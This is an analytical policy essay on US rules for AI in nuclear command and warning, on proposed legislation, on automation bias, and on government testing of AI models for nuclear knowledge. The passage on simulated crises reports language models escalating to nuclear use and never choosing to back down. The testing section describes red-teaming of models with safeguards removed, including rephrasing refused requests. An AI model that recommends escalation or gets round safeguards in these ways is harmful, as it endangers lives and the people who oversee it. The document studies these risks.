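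The framework turned the Pentagon's pledge into a prohibition and extended it to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and any other covered agency that used AI in a national security system. The framework listed waivers under its risk-management practices but not under its prohibitions, so the nuclear ban apparently had no exceptions. However, the ban covered only the deliberate removal of human control, so it would not have applied to an agency that automated so much that its officers stopped checking the results. The rule was also easy to change, since the National Security Council's deputies committee, made up of second-ranking officials from the main departments, could amend it at a meeting.

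Press coverage made the rule sound narrower than it was. PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise with protection* describes a ban on systems that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, but doesn't mention that the rule also covers the steps that inform the president.

Another part of the framework probably did more about false alarms. It set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which included any program whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. Software that reports a missile attack would seem to fit. Agencies had to:

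- test such a program in realistic conditions, and not use it if it failed;
- get an independent evaluation, as far as practicable;
- train operators in how the program was likely to fail;
- reduce the risk of overreliance, including automation bias.

The nuclear clauses in the 2026 bills contain nothing similar.

### A directive that "absolutely needs updating"

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". According to The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa had asked him whether the rules were keeping pace with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones and other uncrewed weapons. The Pentagon wanted to raise the group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

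Michael pointed to new threats and to lessons from the war with Iran. He wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz. He also described a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it released decoys. He argued that different autonomous systems carry different risks, and he expected the policy to change more often than in the past.

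The interceptor is a good example because 90 seconds is too little time for officials to confer, but it supports flexible rules for defensive weapons, which mostly destroy other machines. None of Michael's examples involved launching a nuclear weapon, and better technology would not obviously change who should make that decision. The argument that definitions go out of date is strong for drones and interceptors but weak against a short ban on AI deciding to start a nuclear war.

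President Trump ordered the update on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to revise the directive and required a review every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the definitions rather than rewriting the whole directive.

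The deadline passed on 3 September. At the end of that month Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 version presumably still applied. This record weakens the claim that executive policy adapts faster than law. The Pentagon took more than ten years to replace the 2012 version, while Congress passes a defence policy act every year.

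### What President Trump removed, and when

The change of administration in January 2025 did not itself remove any of the three policies. In his first week, President Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). But Biden's national security memorandum formally stayed in force for another 16 months, until the June 2026 memorandum rescinded and replaced it, along with "associated guidance".

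The new memorandum does not name the 2024 framework, but the framework is almost certainly part of the "associated guidance", because Biden's memorandum ordered it and the framework's opening section presents it as carrying out that order.

| Instrument | Rule on nuclear decisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | A human in all critical actions | Apparently not replaced |
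| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | None in its policy section | Apparently in force, with a revision overdue |
| 2024 framework | Agencies may not use AI to remove the human | Almost certainly rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| Statement of policy in the fiscal 2025 NDAA | AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards | In force, but not enforceable |

The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but the White House may have kept the 2024 prohibition elsewhere. It ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both within 90 days, and standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. The annex could repeat the prohibition word for word without foreign governments or the American public knowing.

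The public text offers some indirect support for human control. It requires AI to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority. An AI program is not an individual, so it could not hold a place in that chain. But this reading would only stop AI from giving the order, and would not require a person to check the warning that leads to it.

Klare describes the memorandum as a turn toward caution because it calls for rigorous testing and bans unlawful surveillance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift toward adopting AI quickly. The second view fits better on nuclear weapons, because the White House kept a general demand for reliable AI but dropped, at least in public, the one specific rule on nuclear use.

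The law requires posture reviews, and the 2022 edition superseded the guidance in the 2018 one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023). The Trump administration does not appear to have published a newer review, so the 2022 pledge remains in place by default.

Hegseth's own priorities are clearer from the AI strategy he issued in January 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claims that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes its goal of an "AI-first" force "across all components", which include STRATCOM. The strategy does not necessarily override the nuclear pledge, but an official who had to choose between them would have little doubt that the current leadership cared more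 about the strategy.

### "Any lawful use"

The January strategy also required AI companies to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use", the Arms Control Association reports. Anthropic refused, and in February it insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. The dispute was still in federal court in September, according to Klare.

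The dispute was not about nuclear launch, but Anthropic's first condition would have covered an extreme case in which Claude chose nuclear targets and struck them unaided, because such a system would be a fully autonomous weapon. The condition would probably not have stopped Claude from summarising warning data or comparing strike options for an officer. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms also blocked uses such as battlefield management and "directing interceptions". Interception is closer to nuclear command, since the same sensors can guide missile defences and warn the president of an attack.

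The Pentagon's argument is stronger for nuclear command than for most other uses. A company that could switch off a model in the warning network, or change it without telling anyone, could block a genuine order or corrupt an alert. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company has that power over AI the armed forces depend on. There is also a democratic objection to letting a private company decide how a country defends itself.

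But this objection is an argument for public rules, and Congress has at least as good a claim as the Pentagon to write them. Such rules matter more when contracts allow "any lawful use", because those contracts forbid only what the law forbids, and no enforceable statute specifically forbids AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The law of war and the president's sole authority would rule out an unauthorised launch, but they would not clearly rule out a system that the president had approved in advance. If Congress banned such a system, every "any lawful use" contract would exclude it without a company having to negotiate.

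Executive policy on these contracts was also inconsistent. Michael said that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and he took this as proof that the terms were reasonable. In May, however, The Cipher Brief described news reports that the White House chief of staff had overruled the Pentagon's designation for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency. The new contract reportedly dropped the "any lawful use" language and restricted the processing of data on American citizens.

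### Oversight without a ban

Congress can oversee executive policy without writing it, as Basumallik and colleagues show with Directive 3000.09. Since the fiscal 2024 NDAA, the Pentagon has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and the fiscal 2026 act requires written, unclassified notice of any waiver. The 2026 act also created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for highly advanced AI. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the compromise bill would have this committee study the "capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027.

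These duties suit a field where the technology changes quickly and Congress knows less than the Pentagon. But the three notice requirements apply to the directive on autonomous weapons, which has little to do with nuclear command. They did not require anyone to tell Congress that the 2024 nuclear rule was about to end, or why.

Policies also need staff to carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had at least begun to follow the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, KJZZ reports. But four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, described the guidelines as "a memo."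 The division that teaches them had filled three of its ten positions.

The survey was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and none was described as part of nuclear command, where certification is much stricter. Its results are still a reason not to assume that a written policy works as a safeguard. There is even less public evidence of how the pledge in the 2022 posture review is carried out than there is for the 2021 guidelines, which at least had an office assigned to them.

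Executive policy is better suited to detailed rules on testing, training and the design of warning software, because engineers will need to revise them often. But it has done badly at keeping the basic rule of human control in place. The 2024 prohibition survived the change to a hostile administration, then ended as a side effect of a memorandum mainly about adopting AI faster, and no official had to defend dropping it. The statement in the fiscal 2025 NDAA remained because the president could not rescind it, though its wording is the weakest of the nuclear rules.

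A short statutory ban would fix that problem and leave the details to the Pentagon. Lawyers might still read it as permitting everything it does not mention. Congress could address this by adding a sentence that says the ban does not authorise any other use of AI in nuclear command or replace any stricter policy.

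## The case for limits on AI in warning, targeting and advice

A ban only on AI deciding to launch would let the Pentagon decide how to use AI in warning, targeting and advice. Supporters of wider limits think these uses are more dangerous. A president is unlikely to let a computer order a nuclear strike, but might well order one because of a false warning from a computer.

Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) is the most detailed proposal for such limits. It would ban AI from nuclear targeting and require senior officials to approve other high-risk uses before the armed forces rely on them. The first argument for such a law is that warning computers have already made errors.

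### Three false alarms

In November 1979, a training tape put a false Soviet attack on NORAD's screens. Fighters took off before officers dismissed the warning, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Officers identified the false alarm within minutes by checking directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles.

On 3 June 1980, screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed an attack whose size kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors showed no attack. A second false alarm followed three days later, and engineers traced both to a failing computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with other digits.

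In the third case, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no proof. He later said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, distrusted the new satellites and had no confirmation from ground radars. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

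In all three cases a machine made the error, and people caught it by checking its report against information from outside the machine. This is good evidence for keeping people in the steps before the decision. It doesn't show how reliable those people are, because three successes are too few to estimate a rate, and a single failure might have left no one alive to record it.

Smaller scares were routine. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that over 18 months NORAD had recorded 147 alarms, nearly two a week, serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way.

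### Why most alarms are false

Warning systems produce many more false alarms than real ones because attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a hypothetical sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is about 1%, though an officer who hears it might think the chance is 99%.

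Counting days makes the reason clear. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, one attack would be expected, and the sensor would almost certainly detect it. The sensor would also give about 100 false alarms. Only one alarm in roughly 100 would therefore be real. As a formula:

P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

A second sensor with the same error rates could be added that works on different physics. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. When both report an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 91%. If the first reports an attack and the second does not, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. This is why the US rule on two independent sources is so valuable.

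The benefit disappears quickly if the sensors can fail together. Suppose one AI model interprets both feeds, and a flaw in the model occasionally makes it falsely detect missiles in both at once.

| What officers see | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 1% |
| Both report one, and their errors are independent | 91% |
| Both report one, and 1% of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared flaw | 47% |
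| Both report one, and 10% of the false alarms come from a shared flaw | 9% |
| Both report one, and all the false alarms come from a shared flaw | 1% |

A shared flaw that causes one in every hundred false alarms cuts the figure from 91% to 47%. Sensors so rarely fail independently on the same day that even a very rare shared flaw can cause most of their joint false alarms.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If the chance of an attack in a severe crisis were 1 in 1,000 per day, an alarm from a single sensor would be correct about half the time. Petrov made this kind of judgment when he considered what an American attack would look like. A model given only heat signatures can't make that judgment, and its "99% confidence" may mean only that a flash closely resembles a missile. A president who hears that number will probably take it as the chance that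 the country is under attack.

### How people treat a machine's advice

People could correct for all this if they questioned the machine, but experiments suggest they often don't. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem that the instruments showed, its users noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

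In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow bad advice from an automated aid, but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed. These findings are a problem for nuclear command, which relies on two-person rules and group conferences, and for bills that offer training as a remedy.

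Experienced operators can also trust automation too much. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though no other instrument showed a fire. Many later recalled supporting signs that the simulator had never displayed. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little were most likely to trust it too much. A president who has had a few briefings on AI could easily be in the second group.

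Some evidence also comes from war. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that Israeli operators often treated the recommendations of Lavender, an AI targeting system, as if they were human decisions.

None of these studies gives an error rate for NORAD. Students in a simulator have nothing at stake, whereas warning officers are trained to expect false alarms and doubted their screens in 1979. But those officers dealt with scares nearly every week. An AI model that removed most of the minor ones would also remove most of the officers' practice, and they would have learned to trust the screen by the time a rare error got through.

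### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Advice raises a different problem from warning, because a model can be right about the facts and still recommend something terrible. Researchers have tested for this problem by having language models play national leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which one language model controlled eight invented countries. The simulations covered five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. In each round the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the results. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly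 from a version of GPT-4 that had not been through safety training. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is useful mainly as history.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Payne found that:

- the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from using them;
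- all-out strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur;
- threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance;
- no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though models did sometimes reduce the level of violence.

*New Scientist* reported that Payne ran 21 games and that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

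The last finding is the most relevant to advice. A president facing a crisis needs at least one good option for backing down. A model that never chose such an option when it made the decisions might rank it low when advising a president, or omit it.

However, these games are weak evidence about how an AI adviser would behave in a real crisis. The models played leaders rather than advising them, and the designer chose the scenarios, prompts and available actions. A model may treat an invented crisis as a strategy game in which bold moves are expected. Each pairing of the three models played only a few of the 21 games, and better models were available within months.

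Human players also use nuclear weapons in war games, so it helps to compare language models' choices with theirs. Lamparth and colleagues did so in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for which 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The results were less alarming than Payne's. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they shifted with changes to the scenario.

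No one appears to have published an exact replication of Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which cites his study, evaluates models on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. Such tests could show whether the models' aggression is a general tendency or a product of one game.

According to The New Republic, the retired general Stanley McChrystal advises Rhombus, a firm that claims to predict nuclear warfare better than civilian and military commanders. He has written that its data gives "previously unimaginable confidence" about an opponent's next move. Nobody can check such a claim, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

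### What Gillibrand's bill would require

Gillibrand's bill deals with these risks through a category of "high-consequence" AI. The defence secretary would have 180 days to set up a process for designating such uses, and would have to include:

- selecting targets for a nuclear weapon, or carrying out its launch or detonation;
- supporting lethal targeting, for example by merging intelligence or recommending targets;
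- cyber operations that affect networks outside the Pentagon;
- autonomous weapons;
- analysing people inside the United States.

Missile warning is missing from this list. The bill's definition of "high-consequence" includes "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", along with decision support in time-sensitive operations. But the definition covers only uses that the secretary designates, so a reluctant secretary could try to leave warning software out. That is almost certainly not what Congress would intend, since the definition names nuclear command, and the senator's press release, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), lists nuclear command and control among the uses that need approval. Moving the phrase into the mandatory list would make clear that warning software is covered.

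For a designated use, an official no lower than an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to determine in writing that the Pentagon had met eight conditions. One is a legal and policy review. For a program that reports missile attacks, the other seven would probably work as follows.

| Condition | Likely effect on a missile-warning program |
|---|---|
| Realistic testing, with adversary interference where feasible | Engineers test it on sun glint, decoys and forged data as well as real launches |
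| A record of known limits, failure modes and assumptions | NORAD knows in advance what confuses the program |
| Clear procedures to override it or shut it down | Officers can switch it off and read the sensor data themselves |
| Fallback procedures | The older displays stay in working order |
| Logs and record-keeping | Investigators can reconstruct a false alarm |
| Monitoring after deployment | Engineers notice if accuracy declines |
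| Training and doctrine | Crews practise with wrong outputs as well as right ones |

The bill also requires an accountable person, or chain of people, for each approved use. They must have the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it, and procedures for passing strange outputs to others for review. Requiring practical ability goes further than Schiff's requirement that a person be present, because an officer who has 30 seconds to approve an alert has the authority to reject it but little practical ability to do so. The accountable people must also be able to see the basis for important outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible", which may be limited for many AI models.

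The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before the first deployment of each category of high-consequence AI. The notice would describe the tests and safeguards and identify the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could send it up to 48 hours after deployment. The committees could object but would have no veto.

Contractors that supply frontier models would also have to report stolen model weights or corrupted training data within 72 hours of discovering the problem. Frontier models are general-purpose models that the secretary designates as significant for national security. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress, so if someone tampered with a model used for missile warning, the committees should hear about it within ten days of the discovery.

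Two omissions would matter a good deal in practice. First, approvals never expire, whereas those in Coons and Reed's bill last three years, and nothing expressly requires a new approval when a company updates its model. Congress must be notified only once per category, so it might not be told about a replacement model. Second, none of the eight conditions requires the Pentagon to show that a single flaw can't corrupt both sources of warning, although the calculation above suggests that this independence matters more than the accuracy of either source.

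Critics have focused on who would sign the approvals. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, asked in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* what the law would achieve if Emil Michael, the under secretary who wants looser rules on autonomous weapons, could approve AI for nuclear command. Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association replied, in effect, that Congress is right to make the Pentagon justify new AI tools in nuclear matters. Both have a point, because written findings create a record that a later Congress can use, but an official whose job is to speed up adoption is a poor judge of whether to delay it. Requiring a second signature from the Pentagon's operational testing office would help if the office still had enough staff.

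### A ban and an approval process for the same uses

Section 3 of the bill requires approval for AI that selects nuclear targets or carries out a launch, but Section 6, confusingly, forbids the Pentagon to use AI for exactly those purposes. González concluded that it was misleading to say the bill would "prohibit" military uses of AI.

The ban in section 6 should prevail over the approval process in section 3. Section 3 bars officials from approving a use unless it meets the conditions, but it doesn't state that approval makes an otherwise illegal use legal. One of the conditions is a legal review, which an AI program for nuclear targeting would fail because of section 6. Section 6 lets the Pentagon use some autonomous weapons, such as those that defend bases against incoming missiles, and these then go through approval, but it contains no similar exception for selecting nuclear targets or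 launching nuclear weapons. Section 8 allows the secretary to ask Congress to authorise a particular system by joint resolution, but only if the system is an autonomous weapon that falls outside those exceptions.

On this reading, the bill bans AI in nuclear command from selecting targets and carrying out launches. Other uses, such as warning, require approval once the secretary designates them. The press release calls the ban "absolute", which is accurate for target selection and launches. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) from Gillibrand's office is less precise, because it describes a ban on AI for "nuclear weapon use" in general.

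The overlap could still cause trouble, because a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the nuclear entry in section 3 would be pointless unless officials could approve some nuclear targeting. The risk is greater because Congress could adopt section 3 without section 6. Gillibrand had no cosponsors at the start and planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to the NDAA, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Without section 6, the list in section 3, which now has no effect on nuclear targeting, would become a procedure for permitting it. Deleting the nuclear entry from section 3, or adding "unless section 6 forbids it", would remove the danger.

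The phrase "selection of targets" is also ambiguous. It is broader than the 2023 bill in that it doesn't require an autonomous weapon, so software that drew up a target list for human crews could break the rule. But section 3 separately mentions "target recommendation" for lethal operations, and a lawyer could infer that recommending a target is different from selecting one. AI could then propose every target, with approval, as long as a person accepted the list.

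The ban is better read as covering software that effectively makes the choice, even if an officer signs it. But a ban that broad would also restrict ordinary planning, where war planners spend months on the standing plans and have plenty of time to check what a program suggests. The danger is greatest when a model produces a new target list during a crisis and the president has minutes to read it. A ban on presenting AI-generated targets that no human planner has independently reviewed would address that danger and interfere less with ordinary planning.

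The NDAA drafts contain parts of this approach. Just Security reports that the Senate committee's draft requires training in how to question, override and disengage military AI. The House version would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. If negotiators kept that provision, the directive would cover advisory software as well as weapons, plausibly including programs that rank nuclear options.

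### Fewer errors and more time

Opponents of these limits can cite the same false alarms. People caught the errors, but old, badly designed computers caused them, and better software might have prevented some. In 1980 the number of missiles on the screens changed at random while no sensor detected a launch. A simple program could have flagged that as a fault before bomber crews started their engines. Strict rules that delay new software also keep the old software in use, along with any faults it has.

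AI could also give a president more time to respond to an alarm. Shortening the assessment by two minutes would be a substantial gain for a president with less than ten minutes to decide. Strategic Command wants AI for roughly this purpose. The Arms Control Association notes that many experts who fear that AI will destabilise nuclear relations also see ways it could stabilise them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise finds benefits in maintenance and operational planning, but states that nuclear decisions must be under meaningful human control.

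An opinion article in 19FortyFive goes further, arguing that banning AI from the nuclear command decision system would solve no real problem. It claims that Russia and China are rapidly adding AI to their own command systems, and that an American ban would remove their incentive to negotiate. These claims are a reason for caution about a total ban, which Gillibrand does not propose for warning systems, but they don't make a good case for skipping testing. A false alarm in Washington is no less dangerous if Moscow has faulty software too.

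The claim about errors is stronger, but whether AI makes warning safer depends less on its accuracy than on where engineers put it. With the earlier numbers, if AI cut each sensor's false alarms to a tenth and the two sensors stayed separate, an alarm from both would be real about 99.9% of the time instead of 91%. If the same AI introduced a shared flaw that caused a joint false alarm once in 10,000 days, the figure would be only about 9%.

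Warning systems had shared flaws before AI. The training tape and the faulty chip both introduced errors between the sensors and what commanders saw, and officers caught those errors by checking the sensors directly. Any AI program that merges the sensor feeds should still let officers do this.

Faster AI tools may not give commanders more time to decide. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times as many as it could process before it introduced Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform. Commanders apparently used the faster system to strike more targets rather than examine each one for longer. Nuclear warning is different because missile flight time sets the deadline, but commanders could still expect faster decisions if assessments arrive sooner.

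The Pentagon could keep much of the benefit of AI at lower risk by letting it cast doubt on an alarm but not confirm one. Such a program might flag a flash that matches sunlight on clouds, or a missile count that is changing in an impossible way. Officers would still need two independent sensors before they treated an attack as real. The program might wrongly dismiss a real attack, and an enemy could try to cause this error. But the 2022 posture review says that American forces could absorb a first strike and still respond, so the error is less dangerous than starting a war by mistake.

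### Tests that could decide the matter

The dispute is partly empirical, and the Pentagon could do much to resolve it by running an AI program on live and archived sensor data for several years without showing the results to anyone in the chain of command. Engineers would compare the program's false alarms with those of the existing system and separately count cases where it misread both sensor feeds at once. They could also insert faults to see whether an error in one feed spread to the other.

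Even a long trial would leave some doubt about an AI program's reliability. In the illustrative example, two independent sensors give a joint false alarm once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. To show with 95% confidence that the program's shared flaws cause false alarms no more often than that, engineers would need about three million days without a failure. They could simulate that many days, but simulations test only the faults that somebody has thought of, and nobody had planned for a training tape appearing on the live screens. It is easier to verify that the two warning channels are physically separate than that a program joining them is reliable.

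Human behaviour is easier to measure. Researchers could put warning crews through the same exercises with and without AI, in random order, and make the AI confidently wrong in some runs. If crews with AI caught at least as many false alarms, including the AI's own, and finished with more time left, the case for strict limits on AI in warning would be much weaker. If they caught fewer, or simply decided sooner, a human in the loop would be a poor safeguard and the case for limits would be strong. For advice, they could compare the options that human planners and AI programs offer in the same crisis, and especially whether both include a way to back down.

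Senators Kelly and Tom Cotton have proposed a law that would fund related research, if not these exact tests. Their Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the performance of military personnel and to identify the conditions in which it helps or hurts, Just Security reports. The Pentagon could sensibly start with nuclear warning crews.

Until such results exist, the evidence supports approval rules for AI in warning more than it supports a ban. It also supports requiring officials to reject any program that could make both sources of warning fail together, a condition that Gillibrand left out.

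## The case for government testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological knowledge

Private companies train most advanced AI models and decide when to release them, so they largely control the risk that a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon. Supporters of government testing argue that these companies can't measure that risk on their own, because the correct answers to questions about weapons design are often Restricted Data.

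Suppose a company hires a physicist without a security clearance to question its model about weapon design. The physicist can check replies against textbooks and declassified papers, but can't tell whether a detailed reply that goes beyond those sources is correct, slightly wrong or nonsense. The company might then release a dangerous model, or restrict a harmless one so heavily that it can't help engineering students with reactor physics. Retired weapons designers could judge these replies, but the law does not let them explain their judgment to an employer who lacks a clearance.

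The argument for government testing is much weaker for radiological devices, since a hospital physicist could grade many of a model's answers from open sources. The government still has an advantage because it holds classified intelligence about what people have tried, but private testers could do much of the work.

Jill Hruby, who ran the NNSA under President Biden, said in the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* that the government has a responsibility to evaluate what AI could do. In November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, accepted that outside testing organisations can help developers but argued that they lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances is stronger than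 his point about capacity, because a company can pay for more testers but can't give them access to Restricted Data.

### How a nuclear test runs

The most detailed public plan for such tests is in the October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. In it, the White House (2024) gave the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to seek to develop "rapid systematic testing" of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. The NNSA was to work closely with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI.

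Testers first need access to the model. The memorandum directed the NNSA to prepare technical and legal tools for moving models quickly and securely to its test facilities. Testers can download an open-weight model because its developer has published the trained parameters, but they need the company's agreement to get a proprietary one. Companies often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure what the model knows rather than how often it refuses to answer.

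In an automated evaluation, software gives the model a fixed set of questions and scores the replies against an answer key. The evaluation is quick to repeat on each new version of the model. If the key contains Restricted Data, the test has to run on classified computers.

Specialists then question the model by hand, a practice known as red-teaming. They pose as someone who wants a weapon, press for detail when an answer is vague and rephrase requests the model refuses. The memorandum also called for tests on modified models, including ones that testers have fine-tuned, or trained further on selected material. A determined user could also fine-tune an open-weight model.

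Finally, weapons scientists have to judge whether each answer is correct and how much uplift it gives. The memorandum called for an evaluation of each model's "knowledge, capabilities, and implications", but it set no baseline for measuring uplift.

The NNSA had to finish its initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model "at an appropriate classification level". The 30 days did not include time that lawyers spent negotiating access.

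Anyone who sees Restricted Data needs a suitable clearance, usually the Energy Department's Q clearance, and a work-related reason to see it. In practice, this requirement affects who can do which parts of the work.

| Step | Who does it | Clearance for Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the model | Company engineers | Not needed |
| Write questions and answer keys | Weapons scientists at the NNSA and the national laboratories | Needed where answers go beyond declassified material |
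| Run the classified tests | Laboratory staff | Needed |
| Grade the answers | Weapons scientists | Needed |
| Read the full results | Officials in the White House and other agencies | Needed |
| Fix the model | Company engineers | Needed to see the full results, but most don't have it |

A copy that testers had fine-tuned on Restricted Data would have to stay in the classified facility. Because Restricted Data is "born secret", even the original model might generate classified information on a company's ordinary servers if it worked out a correct design detail from public facts. The White House seems to have foreseen this, as it required the Energy Department to report to the president at least once a year on whether any model needed corrective action, including action to prevent unauthorised disclosure under the Atomic Energy Act. Courts have not decided how the Act applies to a model's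 parameters, which contain no readable document.

### What the company can hear

Under the memorandum, agencies had to share their test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute was the main point of contact for telling a developer that its model could significantly harm public safety, and for recommending fixes. A nuclear finding would therefore pass from the NNSA to the institute and then to the company, and officials might remove detail at each stage.

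Officials would have good reason to limit what they tell companies about test results. If an official told an engineer which of two conflicting answers was dangerous, the engineer would learn which was correct. Even a general warning reveals information, because a company that hears of a problem in one area can infer that its model's answers there are close to correct.

Officials can more safely share an overall judgement, a list of subjects that a model should not discuss in depth, or the signs of a suspicious conversation. With only this information, the company's engineers can train the model to avoid a subject, but they can't check whether they have removed the knowledge that worried the NNSA, so they must send the model back for another test. The government could instead give security clearances to a few of the company's employees, who would understand the finding but could not explain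 it to most of their colleagues.

### A filter for nuclear conversations

The best public example of such sharing is the NNSA's project with Anthropic. It began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that the company could receive.

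Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. To test it, the company generated more than 300 artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company avoided using real conversations to protect users' privacy.

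The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. From these figures one can work out roughly what the test set contained. All the errors were missed weapons queries, so the 5.2% that it missed must equal the 3.8% of all prompts that it got wrong:

share of weapons queries = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were weapons queries and about 80 were harmless. The classifier missed about 11 of the weapons queries. It flagged none of the harmless prompts, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of a few percent. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

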